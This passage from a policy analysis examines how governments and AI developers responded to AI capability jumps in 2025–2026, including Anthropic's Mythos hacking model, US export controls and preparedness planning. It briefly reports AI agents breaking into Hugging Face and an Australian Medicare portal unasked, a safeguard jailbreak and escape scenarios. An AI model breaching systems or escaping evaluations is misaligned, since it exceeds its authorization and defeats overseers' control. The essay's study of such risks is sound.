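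Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes much of his argument. He argued that five large American companies were competing closely and none had gained a monopoly, that open models offered most of the ability at a fraction of the cost, and that people still had to set AI's goals, give it context and check its work. Sacks conceded that the race was highly dynamic and that the situation could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, suggested that month that events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

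Sacks had good evidence against the forecast that a single company's AI would improve itself and leave all rivals behind by 2025. He had much less evidence about what would happen once AI could automate research, because nobody had reached that point yet. His remark about people setting the goals also soon became outdated. Within about a year, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

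The timeline of policy gives little support to the idea that GPT-5 changed the American government's course:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI safety |
| May 2025 | House of Representatives passes a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| Mid-July 2025 | Administration agrees to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China |
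| 23 July 2025 | White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| **7–9 August 2025** | **OpenAI releases GPT-5, and Sacks publishes his post** |
| 11 August 2025 | Trump confirms that the government will take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the H20 sales |
| September 2025 | California passes a safety law for the largest AI developers |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 chip to China and orders a legal campaign against state AI laws; New York passes its own safety law |

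By the time GPT-5 appeared, the Trump administration had already chosen light federal rules, opposition to state laws and more chip sales to China. Later federal decisions extended these policies. Trump's December order against state laws revived an effort that had failed in the Senate five months earlier, and he justified it by citing the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules and American leadership in AI. At most, disappointment with GPT-5 gave people who already favoured these policies a new argument and may have made their opponents less confident.

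The administration wanted few restrictions on developers, but it also planned for problems. Its July Action Plan called for testing leading models for national security risks and updating plans to respond to AI incidents.

### China, lobbying and cost

Several other motives for light rules would have existed even if AI had been advancing in leaps, the most prominent being competition with China. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Sacks, in his August post, also praised competition between American companies because it "helps America win the AI race". Fear of losing a race can grow with the size of the expected jump, since whoever makes the jump first might gain a lasting advantage. So a government that refuses to slow AI down may be expecting a sudden jump.

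Beliefs about continuity matter most for decisions about chip exports. If AI will remain an ordinary technology for years, selling chips to China earns money and keeps Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers. But those chips could help a rival achieve a sudden advance if one is near. Sacks argued for spreading American technology around the world, which is much easier to accept if no jump is coming. The government reversed its ban on H20 sales three weeks before GPT-5 appeared, so reactions to that model can't explain the decision. A general expectation of gradual progress may have influenced it, but Nvidia had also been lobbying hard, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

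Lobbying over state laws likewise began before the disappointment. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, citing Chinese competition. In late August, investors and executives including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light, national rules. Raising that much money must have taken longer than the two and a half weeks since GPT-5's release. OpenAI was also telling the public that AI would transform the world within a few years, so it can hardly have opposed state rules because it expected little to happen.

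In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He was worried that a model's abilities might stop tracking the computing power used to train it, which is nearly the opposite of planning for continuity.

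A year later, and less than two months after GPT-5 was released, Newsom signed a narrower law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. California passed this law, its first on catastrophic AI risk, when talk of a plateau was at its height, which suggests that disappointment with AI was not the main influence on regulation that autumn.

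## How did governments cope with the jump in AI hacking ability in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend. This tested governments fairly gently, because the jump was narrow and Anthropic was worried enough to hold the model back. A government that struggled under these conditions would probably do worse if the jump were broader or the developer less careful.

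The main American decisions came within four months:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners |
| Late May | White House postpones an order on early government access to models |
| 2 June | President Trump signs a nearly identical order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off |
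| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group, at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts its controls, and access returns the next day |
| 8 July | Administration clears GPT-5.6 for wide release |
| Early August | Administration finishes its framework for early access but doesn't publish it |

### Project Glasswing

The first response came from a company, Anthropic. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was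 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon. Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* reports that a week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it also limited to a small group. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing anything as strong as Mythos Preview to the public, as supporters of gradual progress would recommend.

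Fable 5, a version of the next Mythos model with safeguards against misuse, was released to the public on 9 June, which gave Glasswing's partners a nine-week head start. A partner that needed 45 days to fix a flaw and get its customers to install the repair would have been in time only for flaws found in the first 18 days.

No American law required any of this. Anthropic chose the defenders, the length of their head start and the standard that Fable's safeguards had to meet. It had been talking to American officials about the model, and it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

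### The June order

The White House took eight weeks to respond with an executive order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was ready to sign in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes between the May draft and the order that Trump signed on 2 June. The signed order cut the government's maximum time with a new model from 90 days to 30, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult.

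The administration gave its reasons in the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It credited America's lead in AI to its talent and to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. It also said that advanced AI raised new national security concerns that agencies had to deal with together. The order then set short deadlines:

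- **Within 30 days,** agencies had to strengthen the defences of government computer systems. They also had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.
- **Within 60 days,** they had to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models".
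- **Also within 60 days,** they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine a covered model before anyone else outside the company.

The order ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. It provided no new money, but directed the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had spare funds for AI tools that detect software flaws.

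Giving the government early access can delay access for other defenders. The 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", so if the same rule had applied in April, Glasswing's partners might have received Mythos Preview up to a month later. A full month's delay would have cut their head start nearly in half unless Anthropic had also delayed Fable.

### Nineteen days offline

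The first crisis came ten days after Trump signed the order, before officials had finished either the test or the framework. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Fable had been public for three days (Paul Weiss, 2026).

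According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government recalled models for faults this small, no developer could release anything.

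That account comes from the party the order was against. An official who believed that the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool had failed would have had good reason to act at once, since attackers could do a lot of damage during a month of deliberation. But according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials made the decision without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. A report from Amazon, whose cloud business was one of Glasswing's launch partners, apparently prompted the order. If so, the two sides had a specific finding to discuss, but the shutdown came before they agreed on what it meant.

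The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). "Alignment" with a country's interests could mean much more than resistance to hackers, and the remark gave other developers little idea of what he would require of them.

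The release of GPT-5.6 went more smoothly. OpenAI showed the government its plans before the launch, and officials asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Sam Altman called this bad news, because the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Twelve days later the administration approved a wide release.

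### Tests without a threshold

Governments already had some of what they needed in June. Since 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Many other leading developers joined later. Britain had its AI Security Institute, whose simulated attacks had shown how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. The American government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards before its launch. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills at once.

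The American government had helped study Fable's safeguards for weeks, and then one of its departments forced the model offline three days after launch. The testers had produced evidence, but nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a bypass of the safeguards had to be to justify a recall, who would judge that, or how quickly the company could reply.

| Task | Available before April 2026 | Improvised afterwards |
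|---|---|---|
| Measure hacking ability | Government testing institutes and company tests | A classified American test |
| Repair flaws | Cyber agencies and existing channels for reporting flaws | Project Glasswing and the federal clearinghouse |
| Limit who can use a model | Companies' own release policies | Export controls and requests to companies |
| Decide when a model is too dangerous | Companies' own thresholds | Case-by-case decisions by officials |

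The government was best prepared for work that agencies already did. For example, the order could give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 30 days to issue binding instructions, because the agency already had the legal power and staff to do so. For the last two tasks, no federal agency had a procedure designed for AI models.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, compared what followed the jump to a "pickup game", in which players agree on the rules as they go along. Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, blamed a lack of standard procedures, complicated law and obstacles to sharing information. Without a shared set of facts, she argued, officials and companies improvised, and the government's seemingly arbitrary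 use of power reduced their trust in each other.

Hersman's point about facts is especially convincing because each side probably knew things the other didn't. Anthropic knew how its model worked and what its users had asked for. The government may have had secret intelligence about who wanted to misuse it, which a company can't weigh if nobody there has clearance to see it. Hersman proposes a permanent centre where both sides would combine such information. She was writing about why the two sides failed to cooperate, though, and better information would not have settled how much risk justified a recall.

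The legal basis was weak too. American export rules treat giving certain technology to a foreigner as an export, even if that person is in the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls these rules a strained fit for a chatbot. A model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export office had said that being able to obtain technology is not the same as receiving it. The department could in principle have listed the models as controlled items. But the category that would have covered a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

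A writer at Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme without a basis in statute. That may be right, but Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls lasted nineteen days. A company with customers waiting may well prefer a quick settlement to a lawsuit it would probably win, so controls with weak legal authority can still be effective for a while.

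### A voluntary framework or a licence?

The administration finished its framework in early August, close to the order's deadline. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents. During the 30-day review, the government would hold models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the document, and that companies it had not invited to its briefings did not know what was in it.

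Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had made the full case there in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He conceded that no single step amounted to licensing. But the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, asked OpenAI to limit its release and then told OpenAI when it could go ahead. Having seen what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order.

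Some on the right had reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, described the supposedly voluntary programme as compulsory approval in practice. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* took a friendlier view, arguing that companies including OpenAI were already giving trusted defenders early access to strong models, and that the order standardised this practice and brought the government in.

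The text of the order fits the friendlier description, since a developer may decline to take part, but the events of June fit Conner's. There were only two cases in June, both before officials completed the framework, so they don't show how the finished system works. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily check whether it became more orderly.

Secrecy also makes it harder to prepare. A developer that knows the threshold can build safeguards before its next model reaches it, but one outside the process has to guess. Conner wrote in October that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether a developer in the programme could still share a model with other governments. Keeping the hacking test itself secret is partly justified, because publishing it might help attackers or let companies train for it. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, the deadlines or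 the right of appeal.

Conner worries more about abuse of power than about preparedness. A president could secretly favour a friendly company or give one party's campaign early access to a strong model. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which made it hard to tell whether officials acted out of fear for security or dislike of the company. Conner accepts that another administration might have done much the same. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night of the shutdown.

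### Europe, Australia, Britain and China

Unlike the United States, the European Union had a law written for powerful general-purpose models. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to inspect these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Those powers took effect almost four months after Mythos Preview and nearly two months after Fable.

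The Commission had few people to use them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a New York Times report of 27 September, *As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind*, which drew on more than 20 interviews. The Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 staff, and the Commission did not appoint the 60 members of its scientific panel until June. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

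The exemption is based on the assumption that danger comes from products in use, which is undermined by agents that can break out of a test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The investigations could show how far the exemption reaches.

Australia had a more basic problem, because its government didn't know it had been breached. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and it depended on a foreign company for the news. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Emergency powers and trained staff are of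 little use until a government knows there is an emergency, and a more harmful agent could have done much more damage in those three months.

Britain was stronger than the EU in testing AI models but had no comparable law on powerful ones. Its AI Security Institute could measure what the new models did and had worked on Fable's safeguards before release, but it depended on companies and Washington for access. According to Anthropic, the 12 June directive barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's description includes no exemption for the British testers who had just helped examine one of them.

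On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" among nations, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. An agreement on disclosure might help a country in Australia's position. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so a year or more could pass before Britain has stronger powers of its own.

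China also promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. Its economic planning agency made the promise on 3 November, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The promise came seven months after Mythos Preview, and it suggests that the Chinese government didn't think its existing rules were enough.

Governments made little progress on joint action. On 21 September, a coalition of twenty nations, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, but the United States did not join (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). In the same week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "an extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Trump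 told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

### Would seven more months have helped?

If the earlier trend had continued, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have appeared in about November 2026 (the full range of uncertainty is July 2026 to May 2027). The jump can therefore fairly be blamed for any gap that governments were already due to close by November, but a gap that nobody was working to close would probably still have been there without it.

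Europe partly passes this test. By November the Commission would have had its scientific panel and its enforcement powers, both of which its officials had begun preparing before the jump. It would still have been short of staff, and the research exemption would still have applied.

In the United States, the extra months would probably have made less difference. The classified test, the clearinghouse and the access framework were all responses to Mythos Preview, and there is no sign that the administration had planned them for a later date. Officials might have acted anyway as the evidence grew over the summer, but Congress's record gives little reason to think so. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety tests. By late September it had stalled along with dozens of other bills, and the chairman of the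 responsible House committee did not expect a vote before 2027.

American officials had also had warnings. In July 2025 the administration's own AI Action Plan called for national security tests. In November Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. A month later Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Anyone following the subject knew that AI was becoming good at hacking, although few could have predicted the month in which the jump would come.

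Meanwhile the administration was removing rules and staff it would later need. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. That May the administration dropped the export category for model weights. CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025, in a wider effort to shrink the federal workforce. The administration's stated reasons were innovation, competition with China and smaller government, and these would have mattered to it whatever it thought about the pace of AI.

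Trust in smooth progress may still have made these choices easier. Within three months of Mythos Preview, the administration went from opposing government review of models to carrying it out, which suggests that some officials had underestimated the danger. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made by intervening in individual companies without clear rules. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, thought the order tried to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with a security risk it could no longer ignore.

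But if misplaced calm had been the main obstacle to legislation, the jump should have led to a law, and it didn't. In September the leaders of the major AI companies called for a slowdown and urgent federal laws. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) recounts that Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that only China welcomed, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Neither a calm public nor a resistant industry can explain why there was still no law by then. Trump may have sincerely believed that the danger was exaggerated, perhaps because AI had done little visible harm, but he also consistently put winning the AI race first.

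In Europe and Britain, ordinary delay explains more of the slow response. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, phases in its duties and powers over several years to give companies and officials time to prepare. A British member of Parliament told the New York Times that governments think in years, not weeks or months. Such a timetable works only if the technology doesn't change much while the law is coming into force, so the EU's plan partly assumed continuity. Many other countries were waiting for the United States and China to act first.

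The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the worry's fourth claim better than its third. A break came, and governments lacked powers, information and agreed procedures they needed. But in the country that made the most important decisions, those gaps came mainly from deliberate choices the administration made despite warnings.

### Did the jump work as a warning shot?

A more hopeful reading is that 2026 went roughly as supporters of gradual progress would want. A narrow jump revealed a danger while a cautious company still controlled it. Defenders repaired old flaws, and governments learned what they lacked before a broader jump could make those gaps disastrous. Anthropic's customers lost time and money during the nineteen-day shutdown, but a government could hardly rehearse with a real model and do less harm.

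Some of the improvements should last. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a permanent programme that gives security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits the order with laying the groundwork for a workable compulsory system, because a government can't sensibly restrict dangerous models until it can measure the danger. On this view, the classified test matters more than the clause forbidding a licence, since a later Congress could attach legal duties to the test. Britain's October work on incidents involving AI agents is another sign that some improvements should last.

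Other improvements could be lost quickly. A later president can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked his predecessor's, and practices that rest only on private understandings between officials and companies may end when staff change. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that the administration had renamed its testing centre twice by the end of November but left it inside the Commerce Department. Preparations that nobody is obliged to maintain can lapse, as they did when Ontario bought masks after SARS and let them expire.

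The new American measures are also tailored to the last surprise, since the order defines a "covered" model by its hacking ability. A model that was ordinary at hacking but could help someone design a dangerous virus would not be covered, however far ahead of the trend it was. Hersman expects the next such jump to come in biology. She cites a 2025 study in which leading models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of knowledge. That is some way from being able to make a weapon, but it shows the direction of progress.

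A similar jump in AI's biological abilities would be harder to handle. Cyberattacks happen every day, so companies and agencies have long had ways to share information about them. Biological misuse is rare, much of the relevant intelligence is secret, and Hersman finds no established channel for the government and AI companies to discuss it. Software makers can fix a flaw in days or weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The nine-week head start that was useful to Glasswing's partners would give public health agencies very little time.

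## How can institutions prepare without knowing whether a jump will come?

Nobody can forecast with confidence which AI ability will jump next, or when, or whether any will. A government that responded to the 2026 jump by strengthening only its defences against hacking would be betting that the next one will be similar. Planners in defence and flood control have long faced similar uncertainty. Some stopped trying to rank the possible disasters and started from the capabilities they would need.

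### Two ways to plan

The usual method, which Mengesha and colleagues call "predict-then-act", is to rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Britain's influenza plan came out of such a ranking. The method suits hazards with long records, but for AI the ranking can depend on a guess. Suppose an official thinks a £1 billion cyberattack has a 10% chance of happening each year, an expected loss of £100 million. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might cost £50 billion, but no record exists from which to estimate the yearly chance of that. If it is 0.1%, the expected loss is £50 million and the cyberattack ranks first. If it is 1%, the expected loss is £500 million and the escape ranks first.

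Institutions can identify which response capabilities would help in many different futures, acquire those first, and revise the plan as signs appear of which future is coming. American defence planners and Dutch flood planners have used versions of this approach. For AI, an official can imagine that an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented computers today, then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order the machines switched off. The answers don't depend on how likely such an escape is.

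This second method still needs some warning. In an invented example, a sea wall can cope with a rise of 50 centimetres, a replacement takes 20 years to build, and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year. Planners have to start building when the rise reaches 30 centimetres, or 10 if the sea begins to rise twice as fast, but they don't have to predict the year the wall will fail. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year but could also rise 25 centimetres overnight, they have to start at 5 centimetres. Planning by signs can therefore assume continuity too, because it relies on the signs coming early enough, so whatever takes longest to build has to be in place before they appear.

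### From scenarios to capabilities

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues adapted the second method to AI crises. It has four steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** They cover four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and attacks that use AI in biology or in hacking. For each kind, planners pick three either-or questions. For hacking, these are whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three such questions have eight combinations of answers, and planners look for a scenario to fit each one. This makes it harder to fill the list with variations on the latest scare.
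2. **List capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make up the ability to cut off AI systems that are already in use. The full list has 65 pairs.
3. **Rate every capability in every scenario.** Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score, from one to three, how much it would help and how much damage its use would do.
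4. **Apply a decision rule.** A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly and its use does no severe damage. A stricter rule counts only those in which it would change the course of the crisis. Another looks only at threats to human existence.

No step requires anyone to estimate how likely a scenario is. A government that does trust its forecasts can add weights at the end.

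The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the researchers rated these themselves, with at most two ratings each. They say they consider the resulting ranking tentative. Under most rules, coordination ranked first, both mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The strictest rule reversed this. Mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing systems already in use.

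If the ranking does stay much the same under most rules, a government could start work before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept. But one small team supplied all the ratings. If its members all favored coordination, that bias would affect the ranking under nearly every rule.

The raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in most of the scenarios that called for it. The shortfall was largest for loss of control, where some scenarios needed 12 of the 13. If a response needs 12 capabilities to work, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole response has a 28% chance. That may be too gloomy, since a real response can partly succeed, and the raters were guessing about actions no government has taken. Still, it suggests that a government with most of the necessary powers may be much less prepared than it looks.

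The term "no-regret" is also too strong. Every scenario in the library is a crisis, and the damage score includes the cost of using a capability but not the cost of keeping it ready for years. When the researchers compared their library with the British government's scenarios for 2030, only about 14% of it fitted "Slow Burn". A capability could therefore score well in every crisis in the library and still waste money if no crisis came.

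The method's first recommendations take so few resources that they are worth following despite this objection. Governments should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI developers, their suppliers and allied regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite research in which Chatham House, a British think tank, found that such networks formed only once the emergency was under way in the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19.

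### Promises with a trigger

AI companies have mostly dealt with uncertainty through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a set measure once a model reaches a set level of capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a degree, about $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The "then" is that the developer must make sure determined users can't get such advice and terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. A developer that can't do both should not release the model, or even store it.

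People who disagree about whether a jump will come can still accept this, because it provides protection in time if the capability arrives next year and costs little more than the tests if it never arrives.

The companies set their own thresholds, and these differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm would follow, so a model could cross the first and not the second. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks. Six weeks later the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited who could use it. The most careful response to a jump that year therefore came from the company's judgement at the time, and a less cautious developer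 with the same policy could have released the model without breaking it.

Anterola and colleagues would give every company the same minimum threshold for misuse, based on expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $40 million to $60 million. An auditor could compare this increase across companies. But for now, the cyber calculation relies on figures that the researchers assumed for illustration, and they found too little evidence on biological weapons to estimate any number.

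Companies also do most of the checking themselves. GovAI found that Anthropic's new risk reports still relied mostly on self-reporting. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Even an honest tester may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Quick tests use easier tasks than the threshold describes, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings or might have crossed a threshold. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed one, and nine months later it still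 had no compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high.

If a jump carries a model past the safety buffer between two tests, the developer's promise helps only if the developer will stop. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model got ahead of its safeguards, it would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols. Anthropic used to promise a pause as well. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

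*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's policy director feared a "frog-boiling effect" from abandoning yes-or-no thresholds. This is the problem of small steps never triggering a large review, and a clear threshold is one of the few defences against it.

A forecast can also be the trigger. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if it observes "or expects" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. This lets a company act before a jump, but only if its forecast is right and it is willing to publish an unwelcome one.

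At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so. Governments need commitments too. California requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the speed is wasted if the office that receives the report has no plan for responding.

### How much warning is enough?

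Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to respond to a dangerous capability and, by following the trend, sees it coming 12 months ahead. If the trend holds, the regulator finishes just in time. The table shows what happens if a jump of 7 or 13 months comes on the day the regulator starts work. Seven months is Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, and 13 is the top of its range.

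| Jump | Warning left | A 12-month response is | A 4-month response is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | On time | Early |
| 7 months | 5 months | 7 months late | A month early |
| 13 months | None | 12 months late | 4 months late |

The 13-month jump leaves the regulator no warning, and it is a month larger than the regulator could have handled even with an instant response.

The regulator could start sooner. To finish on time, it would need to forecast the capability 19 months ahead for a 7-month jump and 25 months ahead for a 13-month jump. Forecasts that far ahead are much less reliable, so it would also prepare for more capabilities that never arrived.

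Shortening the response time is usually a better choice. Suppose the 12 months consist of five to pass a law, three to hire staff, three to build a test and one to issue an order. If the law and the staff are already in place, the response takes four months, and the regulator can cope with the smaller jump. If the regulator also keeps the test up to date, the response takes one month. For the larger jump, the only useful protections are those already operating when the model appears, such as limits on what any AI system may access.

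The regulator can work out which parts of its response are slowest without knowing how likely a jump is. Shortening those parts also helps if progress speeds up without a jump. If the pace doubles, 12 months of warning become six, which is still enough for a four-month response.

### Bank rules for good times

Limits on bank risk that were based on recent price swings had weakened whenever markets were quiet, so after 2008 regulators wanted safeguards that would not. One was the stress test, in which the regulator imagines a severe recession, works out how much each bank would lose, and requires the bank to hold enough capital to survive. The imagined recession stays just as severe after a quiet year unless the regulator makes it milder.

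In spring 2009, American regulators stress-tested 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Many economists credit the published results with helping to restore confidence. But regulators ran the test during a crisis, when the Treasury was ready to supply capital that investors would not, so it is weak evidence of whether such tests stay strict in calm periods.

Some institutions have failed to prepare for sudden change. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, were still passing their regulator's stress test in 2008, the year the government had to take them over. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had left the test's statistical model unchanged for years and had assumed too small a fall in house prices. The Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios for 2022 featured a deep recession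 with very low interest rates, much like 2008. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not due to take its first test until 2024, failed in March 2023 after rates had risen sharply.

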